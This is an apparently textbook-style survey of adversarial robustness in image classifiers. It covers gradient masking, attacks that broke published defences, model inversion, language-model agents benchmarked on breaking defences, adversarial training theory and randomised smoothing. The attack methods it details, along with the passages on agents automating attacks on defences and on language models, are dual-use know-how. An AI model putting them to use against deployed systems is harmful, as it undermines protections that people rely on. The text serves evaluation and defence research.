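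For x = 0.66, the first six values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the other four are 0. Rounding every value up to a whole number gives the true encoding, 1111110000. (The paper rounds them down, which would give ten zeros and is evidently a slip.) Each of the six non-zero values rises by the same amount as x, so the attack can use the sum of the loss gradients for the first six digits as the gradient for the pixel. This is crude because it ignores the seventh digit, which is the next to flip if the pixel gets brighter. But the forward pass still uses the true encoding, so any image the attack counts as a success does fool the defended network.

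Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an undefended network. When the defence included adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the published 80% against the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. This is well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. They attribute this to the network having trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one. The masking that misled the designers when they tested the defence had also weakened the attack used in training.

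### What the two intact claims have in common

Both claims that held came from designers who trained on attacks and then tested with strong ones. Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, is weaker evidence for principled methods. It attacks one network, stores the results and adds them to the training data of a second network, which is otherwise trained only against one-step attacks. These stored attacks are close to what the first section called a patch. Na and colleagues' claim held because they had already run the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported the low accuracy it gave. At the same budget, the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70% accuracy, compared with 16% for the cascade.

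Some of the seven broken defences were also based on theory rather than being narrow patches. Thermometer encoding came from a theory of why adversarial examples exist, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN from a theory of where they lie. None of these theories addressed the worst image within the budget. In this trial, having a general argument behind a defence poorly predicted whether it would hold up. A much better predictor was whether the designers had made a strong attack work against their own model before publishing. The trial can't show more than that, because only two claims remained intact and both came from related methods.

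### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest masking. In each, an attacker with more power does no better, or even does worse.

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so it has probably got stuck.
- Attackers who cannot see the model do better than those who can, as with thermometer encoding.
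- An attack with no limit on its changes fails on some images. With enough change, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else. The attack that Defense-GAN's designers tried had no limit, and it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 samples or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

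These checks take little work, and most need only numbers that papers normally report. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so passing the checks is not evidence of robustness.

### The same fault in later defences

The remedies for masked gradients have been public since 2018, but new defences have continued to mask gradients. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that poor evaluation still often holds back work on small image perturbations, which they call a toy problem.

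Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, is a careful example. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, reads predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores by layer and by class, then takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. The designers had better evidence of robustness than most. Attacks that altered a blank image to make the network classify it as "cat" produced cat-like features. Earlier researchers had seen this in robust networks, and it suggested that the gradient was meaningful. The defence also did well against AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that needs no tuning.

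In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checked whether the attack could find it. It found one for only 60% of images, so its failures on the real defence were little evidence of robustness. Plots showed that the attack struggled because the loss surface around an image was covered in spikes, mostly caused by the added noise.

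Their own attack used only known methods. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the released code kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54%. Zhang and colleagues then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that model and tried the resulting images on the original, which reduced accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the noise lowered it to 28%, and taking more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Each sample had only 100 images, but the drops are far too large for sampling error to explain.

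The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Fort found a bug that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program, which would also be a useful precaution for defenders.

SABRE, which filters noise out of images before classifying them, is a much less careful defence. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2024. Carlini (2024) noticed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that its published results were impossible. Its reported accuracy was about 93% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image the same flat grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 95% under PGD.

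Carlini broke four versions of the code in turn, each time by changing one line. The original evaluation had applied BPDA to a filter that was already differentiable, replacing a good gradient with a bad one. Removing BPDA brought accuracy to 0%. In the second version, the designers added a rounding step whose gradient, because of a bug, pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The third version rounded without any smoothing, so the gradient was zero and the defence appeared to have 90% accuracy. Leaving out the rounding while computing the attack reduced this to 0%. In the fourth version, the designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by negating the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, though he did not establish why.

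The designers replied that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which could explain better results under attack. They also said that "adaptive attacks" had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that attacks designed against SABRE were outside the paper's scope. A defence tested this way may stop the attacks in the paper, but the published claim was broader.

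In July 2024, Carlini repeated the demonstration for AI safety researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, at the event described in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). He did not name the defence, but the details match SABRE's fourth version. The classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images and 100% under the attack supplied with the code, on part of the test set. After he changed one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%. He could have picked an unusually weak paper, and a single case is weak evidence about defences in general, but it does show that expert reviewers had missed two of the warning signs from 2018. Carlini told the audience that he could judge an image defence in two days but doubted that anyone knew how to judge one for language models.

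The fault also appears in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier adjusts the input to an image generator until the classifier is confident that the generated face belongs to a chosen person. The result may resemble someone in the private training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers often tested defences with one attack at fixed settings. Smith and colleagues changed only the attack's loss function and its learning rate, which they increased tenfold. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each face matched its target.

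On one standard set of faces, the attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, Trap-MID. Part of this is due to a better attack, since the rate against an undefended model also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%. The gap between each defence and no defence is a fairer measure. It shrank from 72 percentage points to 28 for NegLS, and from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID. But the results depend on the data, since on a second set of faces the rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

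Smith and colleagues also report that models harder to fool with adversarial examples tend to leak faces more readily. If this holds more widely, adversarial training has a drawback that accuracy figures do not measure.

### Automating the attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language-model agents can apply the well-known methods for breaking image defences. It gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images to alter, and counts a success when the defence's accuracy falls below half its value on the unaltered images. The March 2025 version has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but 13% of those from papers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 21%.

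The agents worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, and produced a working one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. In one case an agent got past a non-differentiable step by declaring its gradient to be the sum of the input pixels, which satisfies the software but is useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but its direction was useless for an attack, the agents never found the remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

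These results are now mainly of historical interest. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, already reports breaking 30% of real defences with Claude Opus 4 and 37% with the strongest combination of agents. The newest model on the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much stronger models have appeared since. On a related problem, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new attacks on language models. Given access to the model's gradients, these attacks were stronger than more than thirty existing methods.

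The 2025 agents cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. If newer agents can reliably write tailored attacks at a similar price, attackers will no longer need an expert. Designers could use the same agents before publication, and a competent tailored attack would have exposed most of the failures described here.

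## Adversarial training as worst-case optimisation

Adversarial training was the stronger of the only two defences whose claims held up in the 2018 trial, and it is the clearest example of a method that follows from a principle. Better attacks have since lowered the accuracy figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 by less than two percentage points. Later networks trained on the same principle but with weaker attacks have done much worse. Even in the good networks, the protection is narrow and takes a lot of computation to achieve.

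### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training lets an attacker change each image first:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as every δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the most harmful change. In the outer minimisation, the designer looks for parameters for which even that change does little harm.

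Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied procedures that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation later applied the idea to planning problems in which a designer knows some quantity, such as the strength of a material, only within a range. Wald's opponent picks one unfavourable state of the world for the whole problem, but the attacker in adversarial training picks a new change for every image, so the objective takes the maximum loss for each image and then averages over images.

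The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p stays above one half under every allowed attack, and the network's answer stays correct. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would mean that at most about one image in ten is vulnerable, because each vulnerable image adds at least 0.69 to the total. Real networks have much higher losses. The 2017 network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than half of all attacked images, which by itself puts its average above 0.37. Even a low measured loss would not prove that a network is robust, because PGD may have missed the maximum.

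The objective was already in use by 2015, when two groups trained networks on it with a one-step attack. One group reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that this cannot be right, because a perturbation that large can turn any image uniformly grey. Both groups had the same objective as Mądry and colleagues, but the one-step attack was too weak to test it.

### The training loop

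For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, each update of the network goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Take seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current network, clipping the result to the budget after each.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on the attacked images, treating the attack as fixed, and take an ordinary training step to lower that loss.
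5. Throw the attacked images away and draw the next batch.

For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01 within a much larger budget of 0.3. It uses only one random starting point per image and doesn't restart, since the next pass through the data starts from a new point anyway.

### Why the attack can stay fixed

The fourth step is less innocent than it looks. The best attack depends on the parameters and moves when they change, yet the step ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, explains why that can be correct. Let φ(θ) be the greatest loss that any allowed change can cause on an image. If exactly one change δ* causes that loss, and the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, then

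∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. The reason is that δ* is already at the top. A small change in the parameters may shift the best attack a little, but near a maximum a small shift barely affects the height.

The linear classifier from the first section provides a check. Its worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, whose slope with respect to the weight wᵢ is yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). The ordinary margin of an attacked image has slope y(xᵢ + δᵢ). Substituting the worst-case change, δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), makes the two slopes equal.

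Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most use the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged, so their loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink, which is reasonable. How sharply the activation bends may still affect the result. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy with smooth activations peaked at a moderate curvature and fell beyond it, though they trained each setting only once.

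A more serious problem arises when two attacks cause equal loss. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and two attacks on the same image cause losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. If PGD finds the first attack, whose gradient is (1, 2), a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 moves the parameters to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step would still increase it, but by less. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

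Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The original proof shows that moving up the gradient raises the worst loss and assumes that moving down must therefore lower it, which is false when there is more than one maximiser. The correct theorem involves every maximiser. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version for convex losses, in which the possible slopes of the worst-case loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. In the example, these averages include (1, 0), the useful direction.

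Latorre and colleagues therefore find several strong attacks on each image and combine their gradients. This is an approximation because, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes, an image may have infinitely many maximisers. The method made networks robust faster early in training. However, Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a network's inner values), and that current theory cannot explain why.

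The theorem also requires a true maximiser, whereas PGD returns only a good candidate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at a point that isn't the maximiser is zero, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues fall back on the argument that a step against an attack that fools the network at least reduces the loss for that attack. This is true if the step is small enough, but it doesn't show that the worst-case loss falls.

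Even with a perfect attacker, adversarial training may never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove this even for a linear classifier, treating training as a game in which attacker and designer take turns to give their best response. The game has exactly one equilibrium, where the classifier is provably robust, but training may not reach it. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that a version of adversarial training succeeds, but for two-layer networks and linearly separable data. The evidence for larger networks comes from experiments.

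### How good the inner attack is

The evidence that PGD's final losses cluster closely comes from only ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image and found no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The peaks were far apart, at about the distance expected between random points within the perturbation budget. Between two peaks the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

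Because the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, one run of PGD does about as well as thousands. But these peaks are also the near-ties that cause problems for the argument from Danskin's theorem. A plausible but unproven explanation for why training still works is that each pass starts from a new random point and probably climbs a different peak, so that over time the steps average over many attacks.

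Networks trained this way were far more robust than earlier ones. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

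Network size also mattered. Making the CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. On digits, very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. Separating the whole regions around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

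### When a single step is not enough

Training with one attack step instead of seven takes much less computation, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 it left the wide CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under the one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD. The network did better under the one-step attack than on clean images because it had learned to recognise that attack.

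A one-step attack assumes that the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Training against such an attack can curve the network's loss surface so that the single step lands at a point of low loss and misses the real peaks. The measured adversarial loss is then low, although the true maximum has not fallen. This is a form of gradient masking. Researchers call the resulting collapse catastrophic overfitting, and it is often sudden, with robust accuracy falling to almost nothing over a short stretch of training.

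Later fast methods avoid it at small budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several of these methods on a fairly small network. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ten-step PGD training and for free adversarial training. Free adversarial training saves time by using each backward pass to update both the attack and the network.

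| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training | 40.2% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% |

On CIFAR-100, one-step training with added random noise nearly matched PGD training for perturbations up to 16/255, but its accuracy under attack fell to zero at 32/255. Adding a penalty during training raised accuracy at 32/255 to 3.5%, compared with 4.1% for PGD. All of these methods aim at the same worst-case objective, but whether a network stays robust depends on how closely the attack used in training approximates the maximum loss.

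### What AutoAttack did to the record

By 2020 researchers had published many variants of adversarial training, most of them tested with PGD settings they chose themselves. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced those choices with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying every logit by 80 leaves this loss unchanged, so the inflated logits that protected defensive distillation would not block the attack.

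AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. But the 2017 networks' accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 88.5% for the MNIST network and from 45.8% to 44.0% for the CIFAR-10 network.

Five later CIFAR-10 models did far worse. Their published robust accuracies were between 57% and 69%, with clean accuracies of 90% or more, so they seemed to have avoided much of the usual drop in clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracies were between 27% and 37%, lower than that of the network they were supposed to improve on. Most of the fall came from changing the loss. AutoAttack's version of PGD left them at 57% to 71% with the usual loss, but at 30% to 38% with the new loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

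An attack that maximises the usual loss can miss a change that causes an error. Suppose one allowed change gives the right class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each. The answer is still right, but the loss is 1.08. Another change gives the right class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. The attack therefore selects the first change. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the use of this loss as a substitute for classification error for the disappointing results of adversarial training. These include robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack gets worse on new images as training continues.

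The 2017 conjecture was that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients. On eight of the nine MNIST models, random search, which uses no gradients, beat every gradient attack in the set, and the ninth had no robustness left for it to reduce. This does not contradict the conjecture, but it suggests that the MNIST networks mask their gradients a little. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks were stronger than random search against the original network, leaving about 44% accuracy compared with 53.1%.

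### TRADES

TRADES appeared in 2019 in a paper by Hongyang Zhang and others that has "theoretically principled" in its title. It starts from an exact identity. An attacker succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong, or because it was right but the image lay close enough to a class boundary to push across. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

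Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for image x, and KL measures how far one such list is from another. The second term penalises any change in the answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so it needs no label. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

Croce and Hein lowered the published CIFAR-10 result for TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%, still well above that of the 2017 network. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, reports that Li and others showed in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so that standard attacks overstate its robustness. The released network shows no obvious sign of this, since random search did worse against it than gradients did, so the problem seems to depend on the settings. But a designer who chooses settings by their score under PGD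 will tend to pick the ones that mask gradients. The theory behind TRADES does not show when this will happen, because its second term contains a maximum that only an attack can estimate.

### RobustBench and what moved the record

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed against particular models, to discourage designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy is now 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, it is 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at that budget in 2020 had 27.6% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates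 from 2024, so both records have stood for about two years.

Extra data explains much of the gain. The three best CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's list, at 55% to 60%, all trained on images from outside the standard training set. By 2023 designers were generating the extra images. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Carlini's website, contains an older copy of the leaderboard. The top two models in that copy, at 71.07% and 70.69%, both trained on 50 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. Both models were also very large networks.

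Changes to the training method have mattered less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests recent add-ons to adversarial training on a mid-sized network, WideResNet-34-10. Networks trained with the add-ons published in 2025 and 2026 score about 48% to 50% under AutoAttack, lower than the TRADES network released in 2019.

The current records use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied to a network after training and suppresses small variations of its inner features around their average values. The idea is that attackers exploit these variations and the classifier hardly needs them. MeanSparse does not make ordinary networks robust, so most of the robustness still comes from adversarial training. The last few points deserve some caution, because an operation that flattens small differences can also flatten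 the gradient, as rounding did in the 2018 defences, and the leaderboard's figures come from a fixed set of attacks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) raise broader doubts in *Adversarial Frontiers*. AutoAttack doesn't measure how close it comes to the worst case, and their own combinations of attacks matched or beat it on most of the 13 defences they held back for testing. Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget. When they varied it, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. A record score at 8/255 may therefore be little help in choosing a network to withstand a slightly different attacker.

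It is uncertain how much further robust accuracy can rise. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 record-holder can gain at most 18 points unless it also improves on clean images. The perturbation budget also limits robust accuracy. At ε = 0.5 no classifier can beat guessing, and at smaller budgets an attacker may still be able to make some images truly ambiguous. The recent gains are also hard to repeat because they came with about a thousand times more training images, and another increase on that scale would require 50 billion.

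### Attacks outside the training set

The objective is general in that it works for any set of allowed changes, but a trained network is robust, at best, to the set its designer chose. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm, and neither of the sets they define contains the other. An ℓ₂ attacker can use the whole 0.5 on one colour value and move it by 127 steps out of 255, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ∞ attacker can move all 3,072 values by eight steps each, for a total ℓ₂ distance of 1.74. Perfect robustness at 8/255 would guarantee safety only from ℓ₂ changes up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ₂ limit.

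Networks may still do better than the guarantee. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, stayed quite accurate under ℓ₂ changes as large as 4.5. They added that changes of this size can make digits hard for people to read too. If so, the high accuracy more likely means that PGD failed to find a damaging change than that none exists.

The weights in that network's first layer may explain this. Only three of the layer's 32 filters did anything, and each set pixels darker than a threshold to zero. Because nearly all the pixels in the digit images are black or white, this removes most changes of 0.3 or less. It doesn't offer the same protection against larger changes to a few pixels, though it does mask the gradient below the threshold. But when Mądry and colleagues built similar features by hand into a network without adversarial training, PGD fooled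 it on every test image.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes only that adversarial training seems to work well against the kind of change used in training. Scionis and colleagues warn that a network robust to small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which the standard leaderboards do not test. The worst results come from MultiRobustBench, a benchmark described by Talluri, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. The significance of this result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a large enough change defeats any classifier.

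A designer who knows about several kinds of attack can put them all in S and train on the worst of them. This answers the objection only for attacks someone has thought of. The designer still has to list the threats in advance, which is uncomfortably close to writing patches, although each entry on the list is a whole set of changes rather than a single known attack.

### The price

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel measured this loss for 186 models from the leaderboard. Among those that could be matched with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. Under the weaker ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10, the difference was 4.0 points. The record-holders are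 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points behind on ImageNet, but these gaps also reflect differences in design and training data.

Some researchers think the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. A simple case shows how it can arise. Suppose one strong feature gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 1,000 weak features together give it 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features. If an attacker can reverse all of them but cannot change the strong one, a classifier trained for the worst case has to ignore the weak features and accept 90% accuracy. Each classifier is optimal for its own objective. More data would not help, because the loss comes from giving up useful information that an attacker could corrupt.

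The reply is that real images may not be like this, or not to the same degree, and that part of the measured loss of clean accuracy comes from poor training. The figures give this some support. The leaderboard's ImageNet models published in 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 average 77.4%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches about 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The loss has shrunk, but Bunzel still finds that no robust model matches the best ordinary one.

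Adversarial training also needs more computing. With a seven-step attack, each update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The 40-step attack on digits takes 41. The record results also required generating tens of millions of images and training a very large network on them. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, show that for some visible kinds of change, adversarial training on a small dataset can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does.

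Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. The ordinary version of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 95.2% of clean images and 3.5% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, while the robust version correctly classifies 87.3% and 45.8%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust version does better only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the images. For today's record-holder, the figure is about 7%, if we compare it with the best ordinary classifier and assume that classifier fails on every attacked image. Few systems face attacks that often, so the case for adversarial training is strongest where a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

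## Randomised smoothing and other defences with a proof

A network that withstands today's attacks may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate rules this out for one input and one set of changes. Certificates covered only small networks until 2019, when randomised smoothing extended them to large ones. Nobody has refuted the theorem behind the method, but researchers have found adversarial examples inside certified regions, and attackers have obtained certificates for misclassified images.

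### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is usually a radius R around an input. It is sound if every input within that distance gets the same answer, and complete if a different answer lies just beyond it. Most methods give up completeness because exact verification is slow, and in 2019 it had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 neurons. These conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

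Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy at that radius, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for each of its networks, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about that network's true robust accuracy.

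A certificate guarantees that a system gives the same answer for all inputs close to the one it received, but not that the answer is correct. Suppose the system receives an image that someone may have altered, and certifies its answer to radius R. If the attacker changed the image by less than R, the system would have given the original the same answer. The certificate guarantees nothing about the original if the change was larger.

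### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to every pixel value, records the class that f gives, repeats this many times and returns the most common class:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each value, and σ is its standard deviation. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

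Others had already proposed the method with weaker guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible from the vote alone. If f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

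R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

If σ = 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An ℓ∞ attack at the usual budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does cover a change of 5/255 to each of the 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 5/255, or about 1.09.

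### Why the radius holds

The proof for two classes starts with the cloud formed by noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. We know only that f assigns at least a share p_A of the original cloud to class A, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst case, a classifier that meets this condition but assigns as little of the moved cloud as possible to class A.

An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, shows that the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If p_A is 0.99, that boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from x. Moving x towards it by ‖δ‖₂ uses up ‖δ‖₂/σ of those standard deviations, so the share of noisy copies in class A falls to

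Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5, class A keeps at least 91% of the vote after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1. At 1.16 its guaranteed share is exactly half, and beyond that it may lose. After a move of 1.74 the guaranteed share is only 12%.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size or design. It also explains why noise can work here, although training on noise alone gave Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers almost no protection. Smoothing also adds noise during classification, and the vote turns a fact about f's average behaviour into a worst-case bound for g.

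### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class. From this count they compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too high, and they set p_B to 1 minus this bound. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains. In the example above, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies would have to fall in the guessed class for the bound to reach 0.99.

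Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 1,000 this gives a radius of at most 2.5σ, and for n = 100,000 at most 3.8σ. Taking a hundred times as many samples therefore increases the largest possible radius by only about half.

Adversarial training requires extra computation during training, whereas smoothing requires it every time the network is used. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit the abstentions by moving an image almost as far as R, where the vote is nearly tied and the system often abstains.

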